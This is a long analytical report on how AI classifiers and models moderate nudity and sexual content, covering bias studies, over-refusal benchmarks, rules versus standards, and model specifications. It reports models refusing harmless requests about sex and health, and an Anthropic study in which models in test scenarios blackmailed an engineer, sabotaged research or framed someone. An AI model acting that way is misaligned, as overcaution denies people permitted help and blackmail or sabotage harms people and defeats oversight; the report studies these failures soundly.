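Riccio and colleagues tested three publicly available classifiers on art. They obtained 143 contemporary works from Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against the removal of art from social media. Platforms had censored all of them between 2016 and 2023. The researchers added 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The table shows the share of each set that each classifier flagged as unsafe.

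| Images | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

NudeNet's developers had reported 94.7 per cent accuracy on their own test images, yet NudeNet flagged about a third of the censored art. Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, did best on art only because it flags nudity less often in general, and it missed more than a quarter of the pornography.

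The censored works were a deliberately hard sample. A platform had already removed each of them, and about two-thirds were photographs or photorealistic drawings, so the top row doesn't show how often classifiers flag art in general. The researchers also counted every artwork as safe, though some people would dispute that label for the more explicit ones.

Two of the classifiers flagged WikiArt's female nudes more often than its male nudes. The rates were 8.3 and 5.5 per cent for NudeNet, and 7.7 and 4.5 per cent for Private Detector. OpenNSFW2 flagged both at about the same rate, but it flagged half of the female nudes painted before 1800 and only a fifth of those made since 2000. Style also affected the results. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. The censored works that all three flagged tended to place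 the body in the centre with little around it, but they were no more explicit than those that all three passed.

More training didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained each classifier further on WikiArt nudes and pornography, after which all three correctly classified more than 95 per cent of new images from those two sources. On the censored art, all three were only about 60 per cent accurate, and Private Detector's accuracy had fallen from 78.5 to 57.9 per cent. The classifiers had probably learned what WikiArt looks like, which doesn't help much with a contemporary photographer's work.

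The researchers then used CLIP, a model that connects pictures with words, to test whether each picture was closer to phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" or to words such as "Porn". CLIP correctly classified 84.7 per cent of the censored art and 97.9 per cent of the WikiArt nudes as art. But it caught only 82.8 per cent of the pornography, and the pornographic images it missed mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting. CLIP was therefore detecting whether a picture looked like art, which is a better test than whether it shows skin but doesn't identify the picture's purpose.

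These classifiers are old, and platforms can now use far more capable models. The study is still useful because it shows that a classifier's reported accuracy is a poor guide to how it classifies art.

### Women in medical and everyday pictures

In 2023 two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through image-rating tools that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold to other businesses. One photograph, from the US National Cancer Institute, showed how to do a clinical breast examination. According to The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), Google's tool gave it the highest possible score for "raciness", Microsoft's rated it explicitly sexual with 82 per cent confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity".

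Amazon's label may be literally accurate, and the company said its tool only describes pictures, while human moderators decide what is appropriate. Microsoft's tool made the more serious mistake, because a breast examination isn't sexual. A platform that deleted the picture because of Amazon's label would make the same mistake as Microsoft's tool, even if the label was accurate.

One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, also tested Microsoft's tool on himself. He scored below 22 per cent for raciness when he was bare-chested in long trousers. The score rose to 97 per cent when he put on a bra, which covered more skin, and to 99 per cent when he held the bra beside him. Microsoft said its initial checks did not suggest that the tool wrongly flagged women more often than men.

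The journalists chose their own photographs, so their results can't show how common the problem was. Leu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they used large existing collections of safe, ordinary pictures. All three of their classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men. The largest gap was 17.9 percentage points, and most of the women were doing things like playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Maps of the pixels that influenced the decisions partly highlighted women's faces. The classifier with the largest gap flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, so it seems to have learned to associate people, and women in particular, with pornography.

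The classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. Nyome Nicholas-Williams and her supporters said the opposite about Instagram. The finding doesn't refute them, because Instagram uses its own systems and reviewers and also acts on users' reports.

Newer models don't reliably remove the gender bias. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) used one of the same collections to test vision-language models, which process pictures and text together and can explain their decisions. Two of the models were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women. Switching to a newer model may therefore reverse the bias without reducing it, so a platform has to measure the bias of the model it uses. Reviewers can at least check the models' written explanations.

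### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional classifier learns what a platform allows from labeled examples. If the platform decides to allow AI-generated nudes as art, for example, its engineers have to label new examples and retrain the classifier. A policy-reading classifier receives the written policy along with each item and assesses whether the item breaks it, so the platform can change what it allows by editing the text.

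OpenAI released two models of this kind, both called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. They read only text, so they could assess the clinic's request or caption but not its picture. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to classify a text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time and the smaller one 43.6 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5. The scoring is strict. A model that was right 82 per cent of the time on each of four policies, with unrelated mistakes, would get all four right only about 45 per cent of the time.

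OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform a model that reads a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading approach for nuanced subjects and for developers who don't have enough examples to train a classifier. Health exceptions suit this approach well, because a model that can read "allow nipples in breast cancer awareness posts" may need no examples.

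Reading a policy for every item is slow and takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI first uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning model should assess. A platform could do the same for nudity. A small, fast classifier would flag the clinic's post, and a slower model that can read both picture and caption would clear it. The slower model can't catch violations that the classifier misses, because it receives only flagged posts.

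Some systems let an operator change the settings with each request but don't allow exceptions within a category. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a tool that lets the operator choose which categories to detect and set a sensitivity between 0 and 1. A hospital could switch off the sexual category and a school could make it stricter, but neither could use these settings to allow breast examinations while blocking pornography.

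### A test on real posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network with separate labels for "porn", "sexual", "figurative" and "nudity", as well as for other harms. The researchers labelled every post themselves, and judged 2.7 per cent of posts in a random sample of 1,000 to be unsafe. The table shows how several systems did on that sample. Every system except Bluesky's own was given Bluesky's full policy.

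| System | Share of its flags that were correct | Share of unsafe posts it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Shieldstral | 7% | 96% |

Bluesky's moderation wrongly flagged no posts but missed almost all the unsafe ones. Shieldstral, a model built for safety checks, caught nearly all of them but flagged about a third of all posts. Gemini 3.5 balanced these errors better than either, though nearly half of its flags were wrong. The sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so each one changes the right-hand column by almost four points. The figures also combine nudity with other harms, such as threats and self-harm.

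When the models received only the label names and short definitions, they flagged far more posts than the human reviewers did. Adding the specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and made the decisions more accurate. Showing the models earlier moderation decisions worked about as well for the best of them, but it cost nearly three times as much with Gemini.

The models still disagreed about how sexual a post was. Qwen 3.5 often applied the label "porn" to posts that Gemma 4 labelled "sexual" or "figurative". Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements between "sexual" and "porn" and preferred Gemma's label in 89 per cent of them. Across all the disagreements, however, the two reviewers' verdicts matched only moderately better than chance. On a site that removes pornography but only labels nudity, how such a disagreement is resolved determines whether an artist's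 post stays up.

Safety training also made one model wrongly flag posts more often. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect a fixed list of harms, flagged 15 per cent of posts by verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, although the researchers considered none of them unsafe. When given Bluesky's policy instead of its own list, it flagged 4.5 per cent, while the general-purpose model it was based on flagged 2 per cent. A developer who adds a ready-made safety filter to an image generator may therefore be adopting the norms of the filter's developer, and writing a better policy may only partly correct for them.

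### When the policy changes

A medical reference site should accept a labelled diagram of a bare breast, and a strict family site should reject it. A model that follows each site's policy has to give both answers for the same picture. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this with 265 images and 28 policies, covering nudity and six other subjects. The nudity policies include one each for social media, families, medical education, lingerie shops and creative communities.

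The researchers paired cases that use the same picture, where one case should be blocked and the other should not, and gave credit only if a model got both right. This exposes models that merely react to nudity. A model that blocked everything would get half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100 on the pairs, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. On individual cases, they were right 74, 68 and 57 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for people. Several specialised safety models did much worse on the pairs, with Llama Guard 4 scoring 1.6. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents SafeGuard-VL as a model that adapts to different policies. SafeGuard-VL had done well on its developers' test but scored 4.0 on the pairs.

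Training on matched pairs, in which one policy allowed a picture and another blocked it, helped a great deal. A small model that Song and colleagues trained this way scored 72.1. Its accuracy fell sharply when they left out the part of the training that compared the two sides of each pair. Companies have since released stronger general models, which would probably score higher. But the small model beat much larger ones, so the difficulty isn't only a lack of general ability.

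Some of the failures may also come from flaws in the policies. The social media policy in the test lists medical content as allowed, but it also bans visible nipples except in artistic, cultural or sporting contexts. The answer key follows the ban, so a model that allowed the clinic's picture would be marked wrong, although that reading of the policy is at least as sensible as the official one. The same problem can arise with a real policy if its introduction allows content that its rules ban.

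### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers usually test whether a model refuses permitted requests by giving it harmless prompts that look dangerous. *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A second model then judges whether the first one answered.

*OVERT* (2025) applies the idea to image generators, with 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones in nine categories. Developers need both sets because a generator could score perfectly on the unsafe prompts by refusing everything, or on the harmless ones by refusing nothing.

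Models have sometimes refused to respond to plainly harmless statements about sex. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), researchers asked models to respond to everyday moral statements. Llama 3.1 405B refused to respond to the statement that it is normal for married couples to have sexual relations, citing child abuse. The subject of sex apparently triggered the refusal, regardless of what the statement said.

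Newer models rarely refuse medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open-ended medical questions to four models in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused about two of the 3,600 (0.06 per cent), and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44 per cent overall but 2 per cent in Zulu, so a test in English alone would have missed most of its refusals. The questions covered medicine in general, and sexual health may be harder. The test also counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained nothing useful, so a partly useful answer that avoided the part about sex would not have counted as a refusal.

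*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) offers a little evidence about art, specifically literature. It tested 17 models on 236 questions about literary and linguistic analysis. There were explicit refusals, including one from Llama 3.2 that cited sexual content. Claude Fable 5 returned no text for six questions after three attempts at each, and the reason isn't fully clear from the records.

Image generators can also block a picture after accepting the prompt. In their 2024 test of five generators, Riccio and colleagues found that Midjourney rejected the word "menstruation" in the prompt, while the other four accepted it and then blocked or altered the images. A developer that measured only rejected prompts would have counted the requests to those four as successes, even though none of the five would have given a health teacher a usable picture.

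## Do rules or judgement carry over better to new cases?

When a model can work from a written policy, its developer has to choose between listing exceptions and stating a broad aim with the reasons behind it. Legal scholars have argued about the same choice for decades. Experiments on AI models are newer, and few involve sexual content.

### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to settle the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people have to interpret them when deciding how to act, and whoever judges the act has to interpret them again. A company writes a rule once but has to interpret a standard in every case, so frequent, similar cases favour rules, while rare, varied ones favour standards.

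A simple formula captures most of this:

total cost = W + n × (a + e × h)

W is the cost of writing the norm, n is the number of cases, and a is the cost of applying the norm to one case. The share of decisions that are wrong is e, and h is the average harm of a wrong decision. Here are some invented numbers for a platform with human reviewers:

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the norm (W) | £200,000 | £20,000 |
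| Applying it to one case (a) | £0.10 | £2.00 |
| Share of wrong decisions (e) | 4% | 3% |
| Harm of a wrong decision (h) | £10 | £10 |
| Cost per case (a + e × h) | £0.50 | £2.30 |

The rule costs £180,000 more to write but saves £1.80 a case, so it recovers the extra cost after 100,000 cases. A large platform will soon handle that many, but a small forum for life-drawing teachers never will.

If a model makes each decision for 1p under either norm, and error rates stay the same, the rule costs 41p a case and the standard costs 31p. The standard is also cheaper to write, so it costs less overall however many cases there are. Cheap judgement therefore removes one of the main reasons platforms had for relying on rules.

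The comparison then depends on error rates. If the model gets 6 per cent of cases wrong under the standard, the standard costs 61p a case, and the rule pays for itself after 900,000 cases.

Whether a rule or a standard makes fewer mistakes can depend on how many cases are new. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in 2 per cent of the cases its drafters foresaw and 50 per cent of those they didn't, while the standard gives the wrong answer in 4 per cent and 15 per cent. The rule makes fewer mistakes as long as new cases are less than about 5.4 per cent of the total. Above that, the standard does better. These figures are hypothetical, so to compare the two for nudity, a developer would need to measure the real error rates and the share of cases that are new.

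A single figure for harm also obscures how much the harm varies between errors. The clinic loses some time if a model wrongly refuses to illustrate its self-examination leaflet, but a real woman may suffer for years if the model makes a nude picture of her without her consent. When h is that large, a small difference in error rates matters more than anything the developer could save on writing or applying the norm.

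Kaplow also argues that people who can easily find out what a law requires are more likely to act as lawmakers wanted than if a judge fills in the content afterwards. A driver can't test a vague law on speed without risking a fine. Someone using a model can usually send the request and see what happens, so predictability matters less to that person than to the driver, or to a company building a health app, which needs to know before launch whether the model will draw a breast.

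Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. Meta's rule on female nipples came with at least 18 internal factors, while "Feel bad? Take it down" was an extremely crude standard. People who argue for judgement often compare a crude rule with a carefully written standard, which then looks better partly because somebody put more thought into it.

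### Rules that cover too much or too little

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why even carefully written rules go wrong. A rule replaces a reason with a generalisation. For example, lawmakers who want only responsible people to drive set a minimum age of sixteen, which keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. In another of Schauer's examples, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but, read literally, allows a bear.

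Rules on nudity also fail by covering too much or too little. Meta's ban on female nipples applied to Himba women in traditional dress, and X's ban on putting real people in bikinis did not stop Grok from putting women in leotards.

Better drafting reduces these errors but can't eliminate them. Schauer points out that a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may still fit badly in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined. Meta's old ban on showing "real nude adults" presumably seemed complete until image models could produce convincing nudes of people who don't exist.

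On Schauer's account, a norm counts as a rule because of how people treat it. Someone who sets an age limit aside whenever it fails to serve its purpose is using it as a rule of thumb, while someone who applies it anyway is following a rule. This distinction matters for model specifications because a model could treat the sentence "nipples are allowed in medical contexts" in either way. It will refuse a life-drawing teacher if it treats the list of contexts as closed, but help if it treats the list as examples of non-sexual purposes. A developer who publishes only the list hasn't specified which reading the model should use.

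Schauer describes an intermediate approach, rule-sensitive particularism, in which the decision-maker looks for the best result in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. A model working this way might accept an obviously serious purpose that its rules don't list, yet keep to a published limit when departing from it would do little good.

According to DeCew's review of Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer doesn't consider rules defective for covering too much or too little. When a rule gives a bad result, people can keep it or revise it, and keeping it can be reasonable. In the book, Schauer defends rules largely as a way to allocate power. A police officer who must ticket everyone driving above 55 miles an hour decides only how fast a car was going. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what counts as dangerous. Meta gave its front-line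 reviewers the narrower job and kept the broader one for specialists. A developer who writes a judgement-based specification gives the model the broader job, and anyone who can persuade the model gains some influence over its decisions.

Correcting a rule can mean narrowing or extending it. Schauer suggests that admitting the guide dog seems to claim less authority than excluding the bear, though he doubts this always holds. If Grok had extended the ban on bikinis to leotards, it would have protected the women its users were targeting. But a model that readily extends bans will also refuse many harmless requests, so a developer can't simply tell it to follow the spirit of every rule.

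### The developers' reasons

OpenAI expects explicit written policies to stay useful as models improve, though it concedes that some of its policies only made up for limited intelligence. For example, it used to advise models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, which newer models learn to do in training. Its other reasons for writing policies down don't depend on how capable the model is. Specific policies make answers to similar prompts more consistent, even if a model could have worked out the right behaviour with enough thought. They also give OpenAI's researchers, lawyers and policy staff shared wording to debate, and let outsiders tell whether a strange refusal is a mistake or intended.

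OpenAI also says that a good rule should let a reader take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule, with some allowance for marginal cases. OpenAI's rule on erotica meets this test for a question about reproduction but not for a novelist's frank sex scene, where two careful readers could easily disagree.

Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules make violations easier to identify and models harder to manipulate. It thinks they make most sense when errors would do severe harm, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when people would have an incentive to manipulate a model without firm commitments. A ban on sexual images of real people without their consent meets all three, because the harm is severe, the model can't check consent, and users would gain by lying about it. A strict limit on nudity in health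 leaflets is much harder to justify on these grounds.

For most other matters, Anthropic prefers judgement, partly because it thinks Claude is capable enough to be trusted the way experienced professionals are. It also believes that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour can change its wider character. If Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the user, it might learn to care more about covering itself than about the user. A model that learned to refuse every picture of a breast could plausibly develop the same priority.

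Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company explains that it now gives reasons because it thinks models need to understand why they should behave in a certain way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly states that a constitution favouring judgement is "in principle" more robust to new and changing circumstances. This claim is about what the text can cover, and experiments are needed to show what a model learns from it.

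OpenAI's reasons mostly concern the people who read a specification, while Anthropic's mostly concern the model that learns from it. The two are compatible, since a developer can publish an explicit norm and explain it.

### Early training experiments

Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, studied whether one broad principle could replace a list of specific ones. They used a training method in which a model, instead of a person, judges answers against written principles. In one experiment, the only principle was, roughly, to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised from it well enough to become harmless assistants that expressed no particular wish for power, although the principle didn't mention power. Longer lists still gave finer control, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) summarises as showing that specific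 principles steer a model better on the matters they target.

The experiments used models that are now old, and the traits they targeted, such as a desire for self-preservation, have little to do with nudity. Most people also agree that a chatbot shouldn't want power, but they disagree about whether an explicit photograph is art, so "do what's best for humanity" would give a model much less guidance on explicit images.

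In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a training method that Guan and colleagues describe in a paper of the same name. The researchers first trained a model on examples of reasoning that referred to the company's written safety policies, but left the policies out of the prompt so that the model had to learn their content. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model that had access to the policies scored the answers. The trained models resisted manipulation better and refused fewer permitted requests, and the improvement extended to kinds of prompts that the training had not covered.

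This study is more relevant to sexual content because its policies covered erotica. But its main results combine erotica with other subjects, such as extremism and self-harm, so we can't tell how well the model separated it from art. The method also mixes the rules and judgement that a developer has to choose between, because the model learns explicit policies and then reasons about how to apply them. OpenAI now describes the technique as helpful but "not a complete solution" to models generalising in unintended ways.

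### Examples with and without reasons

The most direct recent comparison is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues wanted to stop models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that tempt them to, for example, blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting the temptation in scenarios much like the test, but misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new answers in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values. Training on the best set of these reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 per cent.

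A third kind of training material looked much less like the test. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the assistant replied in line with Anthropic's constitution. This material achieved the same improvement as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

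These results support Anthropic's view that behaviour generalises better when it is explained to a model than when the model merely copies it. They don't show that standards generalise better than rules. The researchers compared examples with and without reasons, and nobody trained a comparable model on an explicit rule, such as "never blackmail anyone", and the reasons for it. The answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways.

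The dilemmas, which included blackmail, also had right answers that would be clear to most readers. A training set for nudity would need answers that people dispute, and a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer might generalise just as well as one for a right answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, rarely blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Similarly, if a developer teaches a model a norm on nudity using leaflets and oil paintings and then tests it on more of the same, a good score will be weak evidence of how it would handle a tactile model for blind patients.

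### Norms that readers interpret differently

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the specifications instead of the training. They generated scenarios in which a model had to choose between two legitimate values, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios.

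Disagreement among models helped identify problems in a specification. When researchers tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, scenarios with high disagreement were five to thirteen times as likely to have all five models break it. The problems included contradictory principles and ambiguous passages. The models that judged compliance agreed with each other only moderately, which suggests that the wording was part of the problem.

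The study covers values in general and doesn't measure how ambiguous the norms on sex are, but its method would work well on them. A developer could send the novelist's request to several models. If half wrote the scene and half refused, the developer could reconsider the word "artistic".

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) tested two ways to reduce such disagreement, both borrowed from law. For 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a panel of models judged whether the responses complied with written rules. The first method was to rewrite ambiguous rules, much as an agency revises a regulation. The second was to instruct the models in how to interpret a rule, much as judges follow accepted principles for reading statutes. Both made the panel's verdicts significantly more consistent.

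That is encouraging for explicit rules, since it suggests that better wording can partly substitute for better judgement. But a panel can apply a rule consistently and still make the wrong decision. Under a ban on female nipples, every member would probably agree that a photograph of a bare-chested Himba woman breaks the rule, and the panel would remove it unanimously. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also argues that vagueness is inherent in any attempt to guide future behaviour through rules or principles, so rewriting can reduce it but never remove it.

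### Do models follow their specifications?

OpenAI's Model Spec Evals cover as many statements in the Spec as possible with a small number of scenarios. OpenAI reports broad improvement in its models over time, though part of it comes from judging older models by newer policies. The evals' breadth makes them good for finding neglected parts of the Spec. They are less useful for measuring how far a model has generalised a particular norm, which takes many different cases. For example, a few requests about erotica can't cover novels, sex education, life drawing and translation.

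Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, present an outside test that measures how well a model follows any written policy. The researchers extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including the Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and several financial regulations. Three models then voted on whether an AI system could follow or break each obligation in a single response, and at least two agreed on 489. After a further exclusion, the researchers wrote four prompts for each remaining obligation: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model. Another model judged the answers.

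GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's firm rules in 58 of 160 attempts, or 36 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the firm rules in Anthropic's constitution in none of 88 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke them in 3 of 87. The two documents aren't equally hard to follow, so these results aren't strong evidence for Anthropic's approach. Every model, including GPT-4o, scored higher on Anthropic's constitution. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has no connection to either document, scored 12.3 points higher on it. After allowing for this difference, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that models do better on their own developer's text.

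GPT-4o's result is partly due to its age, since OpenAI released that version well before the Model Spec used in the test. On a matched set of prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 broke 31.7 per cent of the firm rules, compared with 41.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Both Claude models broke fewer of these rules than either OpenAI model.

Anthropic's constitution may be easier to satisfy partly because it is less specific. It is easier for a judge to spot a breach of "don't add explicit material to the user's text" than to prove that a model failed to weigh creative expression properly. The test also favours text phrased as rules, but many passages in the two specifications describe how a model behaves without stating a duty. A human expert checked 18 passages from them that the voting models had rejected, and thought that 10 were binding on an AI system. The scores may therefore leave out much of the guidance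 on judgement that Anthropic considers most important.

The researchers also sometimes lost qualifications when they turned prose into separate obligations, so a model that correctly relied on an exception could fail. If "no erotica except in artistic contexts" became "no erotica", a model that helped the novelist would appear to break the rule. A model learning a norm on nudity mostly has to learn its exceptions, so a test that drops them could reward it for refusing permitted content.

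Refusals cause a similar problem, because prompts that a model declines to engage with don't count towards its compliance score. A model that refused every awkward question about sex could therefore look perfectly compliant. Refusals were rare in this test and didn't change the ranking.

Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 obligations, because testing them would have meant asking for content that the providers' usage policies prohibit. All but one came from the AI developers' specifications. Rhodes and Singer argue that the omission makes the models look worse than they are, because models follow their firmest prohibitions most reliably. That may be true of refusing banned content, but it doesn't show whether models permit the neighbouring content that they should. The 88 probably included some of the norms on sexual content, since many requests that would test those norms are prohibited.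 BMMS therefore offers little evidence about sexual content.

Its scores also depend on the judge. When two other models marked the same answers, one model's score varied by as much as 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set of prompts, GPT-4o's failure rate on firm rules was 22.5, 35 or 42.5 per cent, depending on the judge. The ranking of the models barely changed. A developer can therefore use such a test to compare two versions of a model, but shouldn't advertise that its model follows 80 per cent of a specification.

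### How models err when they judge criminal cases

A study of criminal law comes closer to comparing rigid rules with loose judgement. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments. One followed what the court had decided, another applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the third relied on grounds that the law didn't support. The researchers tested models on 128 of the cases and recorded which judgment each model's outcome most closely matched.

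GPT-5.6 was closest to the court in 120 cases. Of its eight misses, seven were too rigid and one was unsupported. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, had 58 misses, 19 too rigid and 39 unsupported. The other commercial models also tended to be too rigid, and the other downloadable ones tended to rely on unsupported grounds, though some of these differences were too small to be sure of.

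This only suggests what might happen with nudity, because the cases tested a criminal code rather than a nudity policy. If the pattern carries over, a strong model given Meta's list of exceptions would be more likely to refuse the life-drawing teacher than to invent an exception for a pornographer. Its developer could then more safely encourage it to use judgement, while the developer of a weaker model would have more reason to keep to firm rules.

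Tu and colleagues also built a system to help the Qwen model establish the facts and weigh the circumstances, then removed its parts one at a time. When they removed the guidance drawn from comparable cases, the system's mistakes shifted towards the statute's default outcome. Replacing the audio recordings with written descriptions did the most damage, lowering average accuracy by 24 points. A model needs good evidence to judge well, and a one-line request for a nude gives it very little.

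### Tests that involve sexual content

Two of the classifier studies tested models directly on sexual content, among other subjects. Majumdar and colleagues found that models judged Bluesky posts more accurately when given specific rules and exceptions than when given short definitions, which favours detailed rules over a bare principle. But giving the best model past moderation decisions helped about as much, so a developer might get a similar benefit from well-chosen examples.

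Song and colleagues successfully trained a small model on matched pairs, which is evidence for teaching a norm through contrasts, such as a breast examination that a medical site permits and a family site doesn't. They didn't test whether explaining the difference would have helped more.

Both studies examined models that sort existing material. A model that writes or draws can also change what it produces, for instance by making an illustration less explicit, but neither study tested this. The studies also did not compare a detailed rule with an equally detailed standard, the comparison that Kaplow's analysis calls for.

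### The platform record as a test

Platform moderation since the 2000s offers a rough comparison of rules and judgement. Facebook's loose instructions left reviewers to use their own judgement, which led those in Hyderabad to remove photographs of kissing. Facebook also added exceptions to its nudity rules in response to individual disputes, but each exception fit the dispute that prompted it better than the next one.

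The pictures of Indigenous women tested both approaches on the same posts, since no published exception covered them and only an allowance could keep them up. The table compares the outcomes with what a majority of the Oversight Board decided:

| Post | Written rule alone | Meta, using discretion | Board majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Himba women | Remove | Removed | Restore |
| Himba dance | Remove | Removed | Restore |
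| Yanomami women | Remove | Kept up | Keep up |
| Karo woman in an article about the Maya | Remove | Kept up | Remove |

By this measure, the rule and discretion each gave the right result for one of the four posts. The rule's result for the newspaper's picture was right only by accident, because the majority objected to the misrepresentation of the woman's culture and would presumably have accepted the picture with an accurate caption. If the dissenting members were right about that post, discretion gave the right result twice and the rule never did. Four posts that Meta and the Board picked for their difficulty can't establish an error rate, but they show that discretion isn't automatically better at handling cases a list leaves out.

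Discretion failed here in two ways. First, it reached few people, because only accounts with extra review benefited. This was largely because specialists are expensive and Meta rations them, so a model that can weigh context for a penny a time could do so for everybody. Cheaper judgement would not fix the second failure, which was that Meta misapplied its discretion even when posts reached the specialists. They declined to make an allowance for the Himba women but made one for a picture that illustrated the wrong continent.

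A longer list wouldn't be enough by itself either, because the system applying it can miss an exception, as Facebook's classifier did with the Brazilian breast cancer post.

The Board's proposed exception, for nudity that reflects "socially accepted custom and belief" and doesn't misrepresent it, would lead to the majority's decision in all four Indigenous cases. But the Board wrote the exception while considering those cases, so this is weak evidence that it would carry over to new ones. A harder test would be a Himba woman who has moved to Berlin and posts a picture of herself in traditional dress at a street festival in the city. The Board's wording doesn't specify whether the custom has to be accepted in Namibia or in Germany.

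## What would a specification built from these precedents look like?

A developer can also specify behaviour through cases that people have already decided. Suppose someone asks an image model to draw a Himba woman in traditional dress at a street festival in Berlin. A model with a library of these cases would look up the most similar ones, read the reasons for the decisions, and work out whether the differences from the new request matter.

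Each entry in a case-based specification records the facts of a request, the right response and the reasons for it. The model uses the library in three steps:

1. It retrieves the stored cases that most resemble the new request.
2. It sets aside those that differ in a way that matters.
3. It follows the ones that are left.

For the clinic's self-examination leaflet, the closest case might be a poster of breast cancer symptoms, which people approved because the nipples showed the symptoms. Another close case might be a topless picture for a pornographic site, but the model should disregard it because people rejected it because of its sexual purpose, which the clinic doesn't share. Without the second step, the model would follow whichever picture looked most similar, which is a bad way to decide about nudity.

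*Alignment as Jurisprudence* gives a reason to expect cases to make a model's behavior more predictable than principles do. A model told to be "fair" interprets the word based on its training data, and its developer can't easily predict that interpretation. Decided cases give the word specific content that the developer already knows.

People can also agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on a principle. In 2023, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of both posts by the transgender and non-binary couple, although its members disagreed about whether nudity rules should distinguish by sex. A library of precedents could record that decision without resolving the disagreement.

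### Building the library

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to build such a library, using legal advice as their example. They started with 33 questions that people might ask an AI system, many of them from Reddit. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which of five kinds of response suited each question. The options ranged from a content warning to a detailed answer, and included a follow-up question. The experts also named facts that would affect their choice, such as which state a company operated in.

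GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the questions, changing one of those facts at a time. In the last step, members of the public rate the responses and correct the new questions. Feng and colleagues described this process but did not test whether a model behaves better with the finished library.

The process suits nudity well, because a small change to a request can change the right answer. A developer could bring together nurses, life-drawing teachers, picture editors and women targeted with fabricated images. Starting from the clinic's request, the group could change the pose, the realism and the audience one at a time, and record where its answer changes. This would produce pairs much like those Song and colleagues used to train their small model.

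### Experiments with cases

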